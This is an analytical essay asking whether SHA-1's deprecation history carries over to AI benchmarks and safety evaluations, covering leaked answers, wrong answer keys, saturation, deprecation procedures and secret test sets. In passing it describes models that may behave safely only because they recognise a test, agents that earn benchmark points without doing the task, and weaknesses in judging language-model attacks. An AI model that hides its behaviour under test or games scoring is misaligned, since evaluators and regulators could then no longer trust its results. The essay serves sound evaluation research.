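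Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the models tried could reliably tell from records of real use. A good result in such an environment is stronger evidence than one from a test the model can recognise. But the study dates from April 2026, and a more capable model might notice differences that those models missed.

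### A benchmark at 97%

Suppose the best model scores 97% on a 100-question benchmark, and experts suspect the answer key is wrong on the three questions the model missed. Whether the benchmark is still valid depends on what people want to use it for.

A score of 97 out of 100 is still good evidence that the model can do this kind of task, provided that the answers haven't leaked. The model solved 97 questions if the answer key is right, and may have solved all 100 if it is wrong. A developer who wants to know whether a model has some dangerous ability doesn't need to find out which, because either figure is a reason for stronger safeguards.

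The benchmark is no longer much use for ranking the best models, whether or not its answer key is right about the three disputed questions. If the key is right, a lead of one or two questions could easily be luck. If it is wrong, the highest scores require wrong answers, and a model can reach 100% only by getting all three questions wrong. A model would most likely do that because it had seen the key, so the highest-scoring model would be the least trustworthy.

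Two real benchmarks come close to this case. The one problem in TheoPhysEval that no model solved gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution "involves some play on the terms in the prompt", so a model that reads the question literally may be unable to score above 98%. Every problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4, by contrast, has now been solved by at least one AI. Unless the answers leaked, those solutions independently support the answer key, and GPT-6 Astra probably missed problems through its own mistakes.

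A good way to settle such a dispute is to have experts solve the three questions without seeing the key or the model's answers. The physics audit suggests that they would often agree with the model, although a carefully made benchmark should have fewer faulty keys than those six did. The experts could establish the model's true score, but the benchmark would still have too few difficult questions left to rank the leading models.

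## Whether the SHA-1 pattern carries over to AI evaluations

SHA-1 is an encouraging precedent for people who rely on a check that nobody can prove sound. Researchers published their attacks, the attacks took years to become practical, and the browser makers' deadline for rejecting SHA-1 certificates fell a few weeks before the first public collision. AI developers and regulators might hope for the same from the tests they use. Spelled out, this argument from precedent has five premises:

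1. Public results show that a check is failing before the failure harms the people who rely on it.
2. The warning leaves them enough time to act.
3. The thing they are checking stays the same in the meantime.
4. A stronger replacement is ready, and somebody can set a date for the switch.
5. Validity belongs to a use, so people can drop a failing check where it is dangerous and keep it where it is not.

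If all five hold for AI evaluations, a regulator can safely rely on a test until somebody publishes evidence against it. This argument is a reconstruction from the SHA-1 record. Researchers who have published comparisons of AI with cryptography made narrower points, mostly about attacks on models rather than benchmarks of ability.

### Published comparisons with cryptography

Most of these comparisons come from adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make a model go wrong. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave a standard example, a photograph of a cat that a leading image model labelled guacamole with 99% confidence after changes too small for people to notice.

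In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2020) wrote that machine learning security reminded him of cryptanalysis in the 1990s. People knew so little about how secure machine learning systems were that newcomers had plenty to discover. The comparison is hopeful because cryptography has matured a good deal since then.

A year earlier, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) had asked "Are we crypto in the 90's?" and answered "Maybe not." One of his two reasons was a comparison of attackers' success rates, which he credited to David Evans. In cryptography, an attack should have a 1 in 2^128 chance of success, and people call the system broken if the chance rises to 1 in 2^127. For computer systems in general, the figures are about 1 in 4 billion and 1 in a million. In machine learning, an attack on a good defence works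 half the time, and people call the defence broken when the attack works every time. Carlini thought the field was closer to cryptography as it was before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

His numbers are exaggerated, but they help explain why SHA-1's users had so much warning (an inference, since he did not discuss SHA-1). Cryptographers' standard was so strict that they called SHA-1 broken in 2005, when a machine computing a billion hashes per second would still have needed 19,000 years to find a collision. If people call a defence broken only when attacks nearly always succeed, the warning may come no earlier than the damage.

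In later slides, Carlini (2022) contrasted the enormous improvement in AI-generated images since 2014 with researchers' limited progress against a weakness in neural networks known since 2013. He said the difficulty of building defences couldn't fully explain the limited progress, because researchers had succeeded in symmetric cryptography, where "AES is basically perfect".

Part of the explanation may be how cryptographers build trust. According to slides from an MIT course on machine learning and cryptography, the designer defines the task, models the attacker, defines what it means for a solution to be secure, and then proves that the solution is secure if a stated assumption holds. Anyone who breaks the solution therefore learns that the assumption is false. AI evaluations have no comparable proof connecting a score to the conclusion people draw from it. SHA-1 had no full security proof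 either, but it did have a precise definition of a collision.

### Premise 1: the warning comes before the harm

Everyone who attacked SHA-1 attacked the same fixed function and measured the work in the same unit, and others could check the final result in about a second. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes cryptanalysis unusually easy to score. The benchmark has 191 tasks in which an AI model tries to break a cryptographic algorithm. Orr Dunkelman, a member of the team, predicted in 2005 that SHA-256 would last five to ten years.

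Carlini and Florian Tramèr, another of the benchmark's creators, had already co-written a paper about a field with the opposite problem. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problems studied in research on language-model attacks are hard to define, solve and evaluate. Its main text does not compare this research with cryptanalysis, so the pairing in the table is an inference.

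| Breaking a cryptographic algorithm | Making a language model misbehave |
|---|---|
| A precise rule defines a successful attack | "Harmful" output has no formal definition |
| A program runs the attack and sees whether it wins | A person or another model has to judge the output |
| Any working attack on a real algorithm matters | Some attacks that count as successes reveal nothing, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text |

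Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence can also get a nearly perfect score by filtering the model's output using much the same test as the judge, and still let through harmful answers that the judge misses.

AI evaluations also lack a common unit of effort. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) describes cryptographers' notion of concrete security, which is the computing effort an attacker needs for a given chance of success. This effort can be converted into time and money, as Jesse Walker did for SHA-1 in 2012. No comparable figure shows how close a safety test is to giving a false result.

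A faster attack on SHA-1 was clearly a sign of weakness, but a failing benchmark can look like progress. When a benchmark's answers leak into training data, scores go up, just as they do when models get better. The developer with the highest score has little reason to investigate. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, add that the people who built a benchmark may resist retiring it to protect their earlier work and reputations.

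But some failures of AI tests are as easy to demonstrate as a collision. When OpenAI got models to reproduce the original fixes from SWE-bench Verified, the output was direct evidence of a leak. Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm that the answer key for the rope problem in PHYBench rejected a correct formula. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues mention a simple comparison in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. Auditors have also found benchmarks on which an AI agent can earn points without doing the task.

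These demonstrations prove that the scoring is unsound, because a model could earn full marks without doing the task, but they don't prove that any particular model did so. Similarly, the two PDFs of 2017 proved that someone could cheat a SHA-1 check, but not that any particular signature was forged. In both cases, a careful user should stop trusting the check without waiting for proof of actual fraud.

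Easy verification does not fully protect an evaluation. Fluri and colleagues used an AI model to help make easier versions of algorithms that nobody had broken. Some of these versions contained accidental flaws that the automatic checker missed and the tested models exploited. A model could solve such a task within the rules without showing the skill the task was meant to measure.

Announcing a leak in an AI benchmark also warns fewer people than announcing a break in a hash function. Fluri and colleagues point out that breaking an algorithm invalidates every system built on it at once. That makes a break more dangerous, but it also means that one paper can warn everybody. A leak in one AI benchmark gives only indirect evidence about others, so somebody has to check each one.

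The premise therefore holds for leaked questions, wrong answer keys and scoring that can be cheated, as long as outsiders can inspect the test and someone does. It is much weaker for tests of whether a model will behave safely. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test produces the same output as one that would behave well anyway, so there is no output to exhibit as evidence that the test failed.

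Carlini, who has made a career of breaking defences, said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image model works. In one case he changed a single character in the code that tested a published defence, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 5%. He didn't think anyone could tell that quickly whether a defence for a language model works.

### Premise 2: there is time to act

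SHA-1 had been a standard for ten years when Wang's team published a theoretical break, and the first collision came twelve years later. Models saturated Tier 4 of FrontierMath 14 months after its release. SHA-1 lasted about 19 times as long, counting from its release to the first collision. Truong and colleagues write that models saturated GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year.

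This comparison is unfair to the benchmarks in two ways. First, saturation is much milder than a collision. When Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, people lost a way to rank the best models, but nobody could use the result to commit fraud. Second, the important period for SHA-1 was the twelve years between the theoretical break and the collision, when users knew of the danger and could still avoid it.

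Benchmarks are also easier to replace than hash functions. Moving to a new hash function takes years, partly because old devices stay in use for a long time. A developer can run a new benchmark on an existing model straight away, which San Joaquin and colleagues give as a reason why retiring a benchmark is cheaper and faster than retiring a set of training data. Writing good new questions is slower and may take experts months. A year's warning could therefore be enough for a benchmark, though it would have been far too short for SHA-1.

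More time does not help people who ignore the warning. Boaz Barak used MD5 to make this point in his 2025 course on AI safety at Harvard. Lecture notes by a student, Ege Cakar, include a timeline from MD5's design in 1991 to the discovery of the Flame malware in 2012. Researchers found a full collision for the compression function in 1996 and one for the whole hash function in 2004, and by 2006 a laptop could find a collision in a minute. Cakar writes that the security field had roughly 15 years to prepare, but many people dismissed the attacks as academic until they caused real-world damage. He concludes that designers should build security in from the start instead of repairing systems afterwards.

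Time is also of little use if nobody knows how to build something better. By Carlini's count, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on misleading changes to images in about ten years. Progress on a standard version of the problem looked steady until 2020, and if that trend had continued, defended models would have been about 90% accurate under attack by the time of his talk, but progress levelled off. He told his audience, who worked on making language models behave safely, that they had a harder problem and maybe less time.

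A short warning that a test is faulty is tolerable when people use the test to compare models, but dangerous when they use it to approve a release that nobody can undo. Suppose a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, finds none, and publishes the model for anyone to download. If somebody shows a month later that the test was faulty, the company can replace the test within days but cannot recall the copies. SHA-1 had a similar problem with old signatures, although the people relying on them could often look for other evidence, such as a paper copy of the contract.

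### Premise 3: the thing being checked stays the same

SHA-1 is the same function today as in 1995, and the files it checks do not change in response to it. Only the attacks improved, so the attackers' papers gave a reasonable picture of how far they had progressed. In an AI evaluation, the questions stay fixed while the models get better. A developer may also train a model on the kind of task in the test. Koyejo's Stanford essay *Compass and certificate* cites evidence that this distorts comparisons between model families, even though it isn't cheating. A higher score may reflect greater ability, more practice at that type of question, leaked answers, or all of these.

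A test of ability is supposed to respond when models improve, just as a thermometer is supposed to show a higher number on a hot day. The task for such tests is to separate real improvement from other causes of higher scores. Fluri and colleagues tried to do so by reading the records of the models' successful attacks on algorithms that people had already broken. In many cases the models had found a different attack or a variant of the known one, which suggests they were doing more than remembering a paper.

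The reply doesn't work for tests that a model passes by not doing something, such as writing malicious code. A more capable model may pass such a test because it can tell that it is being tested, so greater capability can make the test less reliable as well as more necessary. SHA-1 did not have this problem, because a file can't detect that it is being hashed.

The model may also change after the test. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update many influential models without announcing it, and that outsiders who test a model are often testing the filters around it as well. A published safety score may then describe a system that no longer exists. A developer who downloads a model can avoid this by recording the SHA-256 hashes of its files, which ties the score to one exact version. If a model runs only on a company's servers, users have to trust the company about which version they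 are getting.

But a test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, and this is where AI evaluations most resemble SHA-1. Suppose evaluators find in January that a downloadable model cannot carry out some dangerous task. The files are the same in December, but people have had eleven months to find better prompts, give the model better tools or train it further. Rando and colleagues note that attackers who can both alter a model and choose its input have broken many recent defences. The January result was evidence only of what the evaluators could get the model to do with the methods and money they had then, and the evidence for SHA-1's security in 2004 was limited in the same way.

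*CryptanalysisBench* shows how much money can matter. The models it tested attacked 49 algorithms with known practical breaks, and each broke between 32 and 42 of them. When a model failed, it had usually identified the right weakness but used up its budget before it could turn the idea into working code. The same models would probably have succeeded more often with a larger budget.

Plotting success against running time, money and the amount of text the model processed, as Fluri and colleagues do, may partly make up for the missing unit of effort. "No attack found for $1,000" is a more useful result than "cannot do it", since readers can judge whether an attacker might spend $100,000. It is still less useful than the figure of 2^61 hash computations, because someone could calculate in advance the total computation that attack needed. Nobody knows how to calculate the effort needed to get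 a dangerous answer out of a model that has so far refused.

### Premise 4: a replacement is ready and somebody can set a date

SHA-1's users could move to SHA-256, and NIST and the browser makers could set deadlines for the move. AI benchmarks often have successors too, but a lasting successor is harder to make.

The designers of a hash function can add a large safety margin by making the hash value longer. Going from 160 bits to 256 multiplies the work needed for a brute-force collision by 2^48, provided the design is sound. People who write exam questions have no such control over difficulty. Even in cryptanalysis, where researchers can weaken an algorithm step by step, the steps are uneven. Fluri and colleagues report that the best attacks on shortened versions of AES take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. On a machine that performs a billion operations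 per second, those attacks would take an instant, 18 minutes and 40 trillion years, respectively. A six-round benchmark would therefore be too easy, while a seven-round one might be impossible.

Their benchmark does at least include harder problems to use once models solve the easier ones, namely widely used algorithms for which no practical attack is known. Its creators also plan to add stronger versions of the other algorithms as models improve.

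Somebody must also decide when an old benchmark should go. San Joaquin and colleagues proposed a procedure in July 2025, with seven criteria:

| Reason to retire a benchmark | Example |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Top scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, are close to the limit |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked questions |
| Statistical bias | A model does well at spotting anomalies by calling nearly everything normal |
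| Wrong answers in the key | 57% of the MMLU virology questions that reviewers examined had errors |
| Obsolete task | Unscrambling words counts as much as reasoning about causes |
| Outdated assumptions | A test asks for one fact from a long text, while real work requires several |
| Changed meanings | People no longer understand the labels as they did when the test was written |

A benchmark can be deprecated in full or in part. Partial deprecation means repairing the benchmark, for example by removing leaked questions, and publishing the result as a new version. San Joaquin and colleagues think this may be enough for contamination or statistical bias, but that an obsolete task or outdated assumption usually calls for full deprecation. For a faulty answer key, the choice depends on how many questions are affected.

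San Joaquin and colleagues want evaluators to stop using a deprecated benchmark for current and future models, with exceptions for research and archives. Their use of "deprecated" is closer to what NIST calls "disallowed" than to what NIST calls "deprecated."

SHA-0's replacement by SHA-1 looks like a partial deprecation in this sense, though that comparison is an inference. NIST removed one flaw and kept nearly everything else, including the local collisions that researchers later used against SHA-1. A repaired benchmark carries the same risk. Its maker may delete the questions known to have leaked, but the rest were online for just as long, and some may have leaked unnoticed. A repair is safest when the fault is confined to the items removed, as with a wrong answer in the key.

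The proposal's seven criteria have no thresholds like NIST's 112-bit minimum for new signatures, which anyone could check an algorithm against. San Joaquin and colleagues compare the criteria to case law, in which people develop a sense of what is acceptable from earlier decisions. That is reasonable for a young field, but it gives a developer who likes an old benchmark plenty of room to argue for keeping it.

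Benchmark developers know their own tests best, but some have abandoned them, so San Joaquin and colleagues would let government agencies and industry groups publish lists of deprecated benchmarks, with a right of appeal. Their main example is the EU's AI Office, which would review benchmarks that test for dangerous abilities, explain each decision, name alternatives and say how to interpret past results. Companies with models on the EU market would then have to update their published documentation by a set date.

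If the AI Office adopted this plan, it would come closer than anyone else to the role that browser makers played for SHA-1, but with a weaker tool. A browser that rejects a certificate makes the site hard to visit, so the owner has to act, whereas a company can correct a model's documentation and keep selling the model. OpenAI had even less power over SWE-bench Verified, since it could only advise its competitors to stop reporting scores.

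### What official guidance offers so far

NIST has also begun to write guidance on AI evaluation, but it has much less authority here than it had over SHA-1. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asked for comments on a draft by March 31 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The practices are voluntary, so NIST can't use them to make anyone stop using an outdated test.

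According to a comment from researchers at Princeton, the draft's first two practices are to define an evaluation's objective and to choose benchmarks that meet it. Someone who followed both would have to drop a benchmark that no longer met its objective. The researchers thought the draft should also treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough.

The international best-practice document published in July 2026 by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves a larger gap because it excludes both the design of new evaluations and "the interpretation of results". An evaluator who follows it exactly therefore gets no advice on whether a score of 97% is still meaningful.

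The premise was true of SHA-1 because one agency wrote the standard, had a successor ready and could forbid a large group of users from using the old function, and because a few companies controlled what browsers accepted. AI evaluation has the beginnings of a standards agency and of ready successors, but very little power to forbid old evaluations or control which ones are accepted.

### Secret questions and public design

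A replacement benchmark will last longer if its questions stay out of training data, and the obvious way to keep them out is to keep them secret. Truong and colleagues argue for keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private while publishing its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does).

Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST has similarly tested face recognition on images that companies never see, and has often kept them secret even after the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST now has a programme for testing AI models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle images as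 well as text.

Economic theory offers some support for using a hidden set of questions that changes regularly. Truong and colleagues cite economic models in which an evaluator sets the rules and the person being evaluated decides whether to improve or to game the rules. In most of these models, some secrecy or randomness makes gaming less worthwhile, and a hidden set of questions that changes regularly provides both.

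The proposal resembles an old rule in cryptography, although this comparison is an inference. The rule is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In a benchmark of this kind, the design corresponds to the published algorithm and the questions to the key.

A benchmark is also harder to keep secret than a key. A computer can generate a new key instantly, but experts need a long time to write new questions. Using a key doesn't reveal it, whereas testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the developer every question. Truong and colleagues recognise this second problem and recommend replacing questions regularly, generating new ones automatically and limiting how often anyone can run the test.

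Secrecy creates another problem that SHA-1's users never had. Outside physicists found dozens of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. If only the owner can see the questions, outsiders have to trust that the answers are right, which is harder when the owner has a financial interest. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers.

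Developers can exploit a test's scoring even when they can't see its questions in advance. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers to a prompt they have just written, so nobody can memorise the test. But its scoring formula is public and fixed, and developers can try out many versions of a model. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest.

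Secret questions also don't prevent saturation, because a model can become good at the task. They make a high score more believable, but the benchmark may need replacing just as soon.

### Premise 5: validity belongs to a use

SHA-1 became unsafe for signatures years before anyone had reason to worry about it in HMAC, and NIST wrote separate rules for the two uses. The premise that a check's validity depends on its use carries over best to AI evaluations, and AI researchers have reached a similar view independently. Koyejo argues that people should ask which decision a benchmark is valid for rather than whether it is valid.

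He distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. Researchers can use it as a compass to check whether they are heading in the right direction, and outsiders can use it as a certificate that a system is good enough to trust. A compass only has to put models in roughly the right order, but a certificate needs a score that is meaningful in itself. Education researchers have called these uses formative and summative evaluation since the 1960s, and he thinks AI researchers who argue about benchmarks often have different uses in mind.

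His best evidence is a 2019 experiment by Benjamin Recht and colleagues. They followed the original method to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark. Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed.

The old benchmark was still good for comparing models when it was already poor for certifying that a model met a fixed standard. If a regulator had required 75% accuracy, a model that scored 80% on the old test would have passed, but on the new test it would have scored between 66% and 69% and failed. A researcher choosing between that model and one that scored 74% on the old test would very probably have made the same choice using the new one.

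Koyejo warns against reading too much into this result. The new images were harder but of the same kind, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when answers leak or models are trained for the test, either of which can change the order as well.

Benchmarks differ from SHA-1 in which use fails first. Hash collisions are easier to find than preimages, so signatures were always going to be in danger before passwords. For a benchmark, which use fails first depends on the cause of the failure. In Recht's experiment, the scores were misleading but the ranking of the models held. A saturated benchmark is useless for ranking models, but a score of 97% may still show that a model can do the task. People who want to keep a failing benchmark for its safer uses first have to find out what is wrong with it.

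Judson and Feigenbaum draw a distinction that helps explain why this is harder for AI, although they don't apply it to benchmarks. They call an assumption separable if it can be judged without knowing what it will be used for. The assumption that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve is separable, because a problem that is hard for one purpose is hard for every other. Other assumptions concern whether a model of the world fits a particular situation, such as whether a dataset represents the people a system will serve. These can't be true in general, so somebody has to check them again for each new use.

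"Nobody can find a SHA-1 collision" was an assumption that could be separated from the systems relying on it. Once it failed, everyone knew it had failed everywhere, and each user only had to work out whether their system depended on it. Even that was hard enough that experts got it wrong about IKE. What a benchmark result implies depends almost entirely on assumptions specific to each use. Whether a model that answers medical exam questions correctly will give good advice in a hospital depends on the hospital, its patients and how the staff use it. NIST (2026) likewise said in August, when it announced a framework for testing AI systems, that requirements and methods vary significantly between applications.

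Who is harmed by a flawed evaluation also depends on how it is used. A research team that uses one as a compass wastes some of its own time and computing. When one used as a certificate lets an unsafe system through, the harm usually falls on people who had no say in the test. Regulators need the strongest evidence but have the fewest ways of getting it. A company buying AI software can protect itself by trying the system on a small scale before it commits. Koyejo notes that a regulator often can't do that, and must also expect companies to optimise for whatever score is named in the rule.

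He thinks people mostly do not yet know how to build such a certificate for general-purpose AI. Certificates of this kind exist for narrower products such as aircraft and medical devices. Cryptography has one too, in NIST's programme for testing modules the government buys, but its testers can compare a module's output with the one correct hash value that the standard defines.

A list of permitted uses, like NIST's rule allowing SHA-1 for HMAC but not for generating signatures, is therefore not enough to decide when a benchmark can still be used. A laboratory might reasonably use SWE-bench Verified to see whether a small model in training is improving, provided the leaked answers aren't responsible for the gain. It would need different evidence to tell a regulator that its best model can't do a programmer's work unaided, because the benchmark's faulty tests could make that model look less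 capable than it is.
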